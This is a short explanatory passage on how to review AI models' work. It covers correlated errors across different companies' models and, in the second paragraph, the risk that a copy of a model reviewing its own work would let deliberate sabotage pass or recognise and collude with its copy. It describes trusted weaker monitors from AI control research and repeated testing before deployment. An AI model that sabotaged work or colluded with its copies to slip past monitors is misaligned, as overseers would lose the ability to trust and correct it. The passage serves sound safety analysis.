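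Using a different company's model helps only partly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched about 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using another company's model may help less as models improve.

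Deliberate sabotage is a worse problem than an honest mistake, because a copy of the model reviewing the work would have the same reasons to let the sabotage through, and the two might recognise each other's work. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues therefore tested a weaker model as the monitor, one too limited to be dangerous by itself, and sent the most suspicious work to a small number of trusted people. The weaker model misses more sabotage, but it isn't reviewing the work of its own copy.

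The sameness of copies does have one advantage. A company can run a model through its own tasks a thousand times before giving it real work, which is a far more thorough test than a job interview. The results apply to every copy the company later uses, provided the weights, instructions and tools stay the same. The company could use part of the effort it saves to find a different kind of reviewer, such as a test program or a person who knows the customer.
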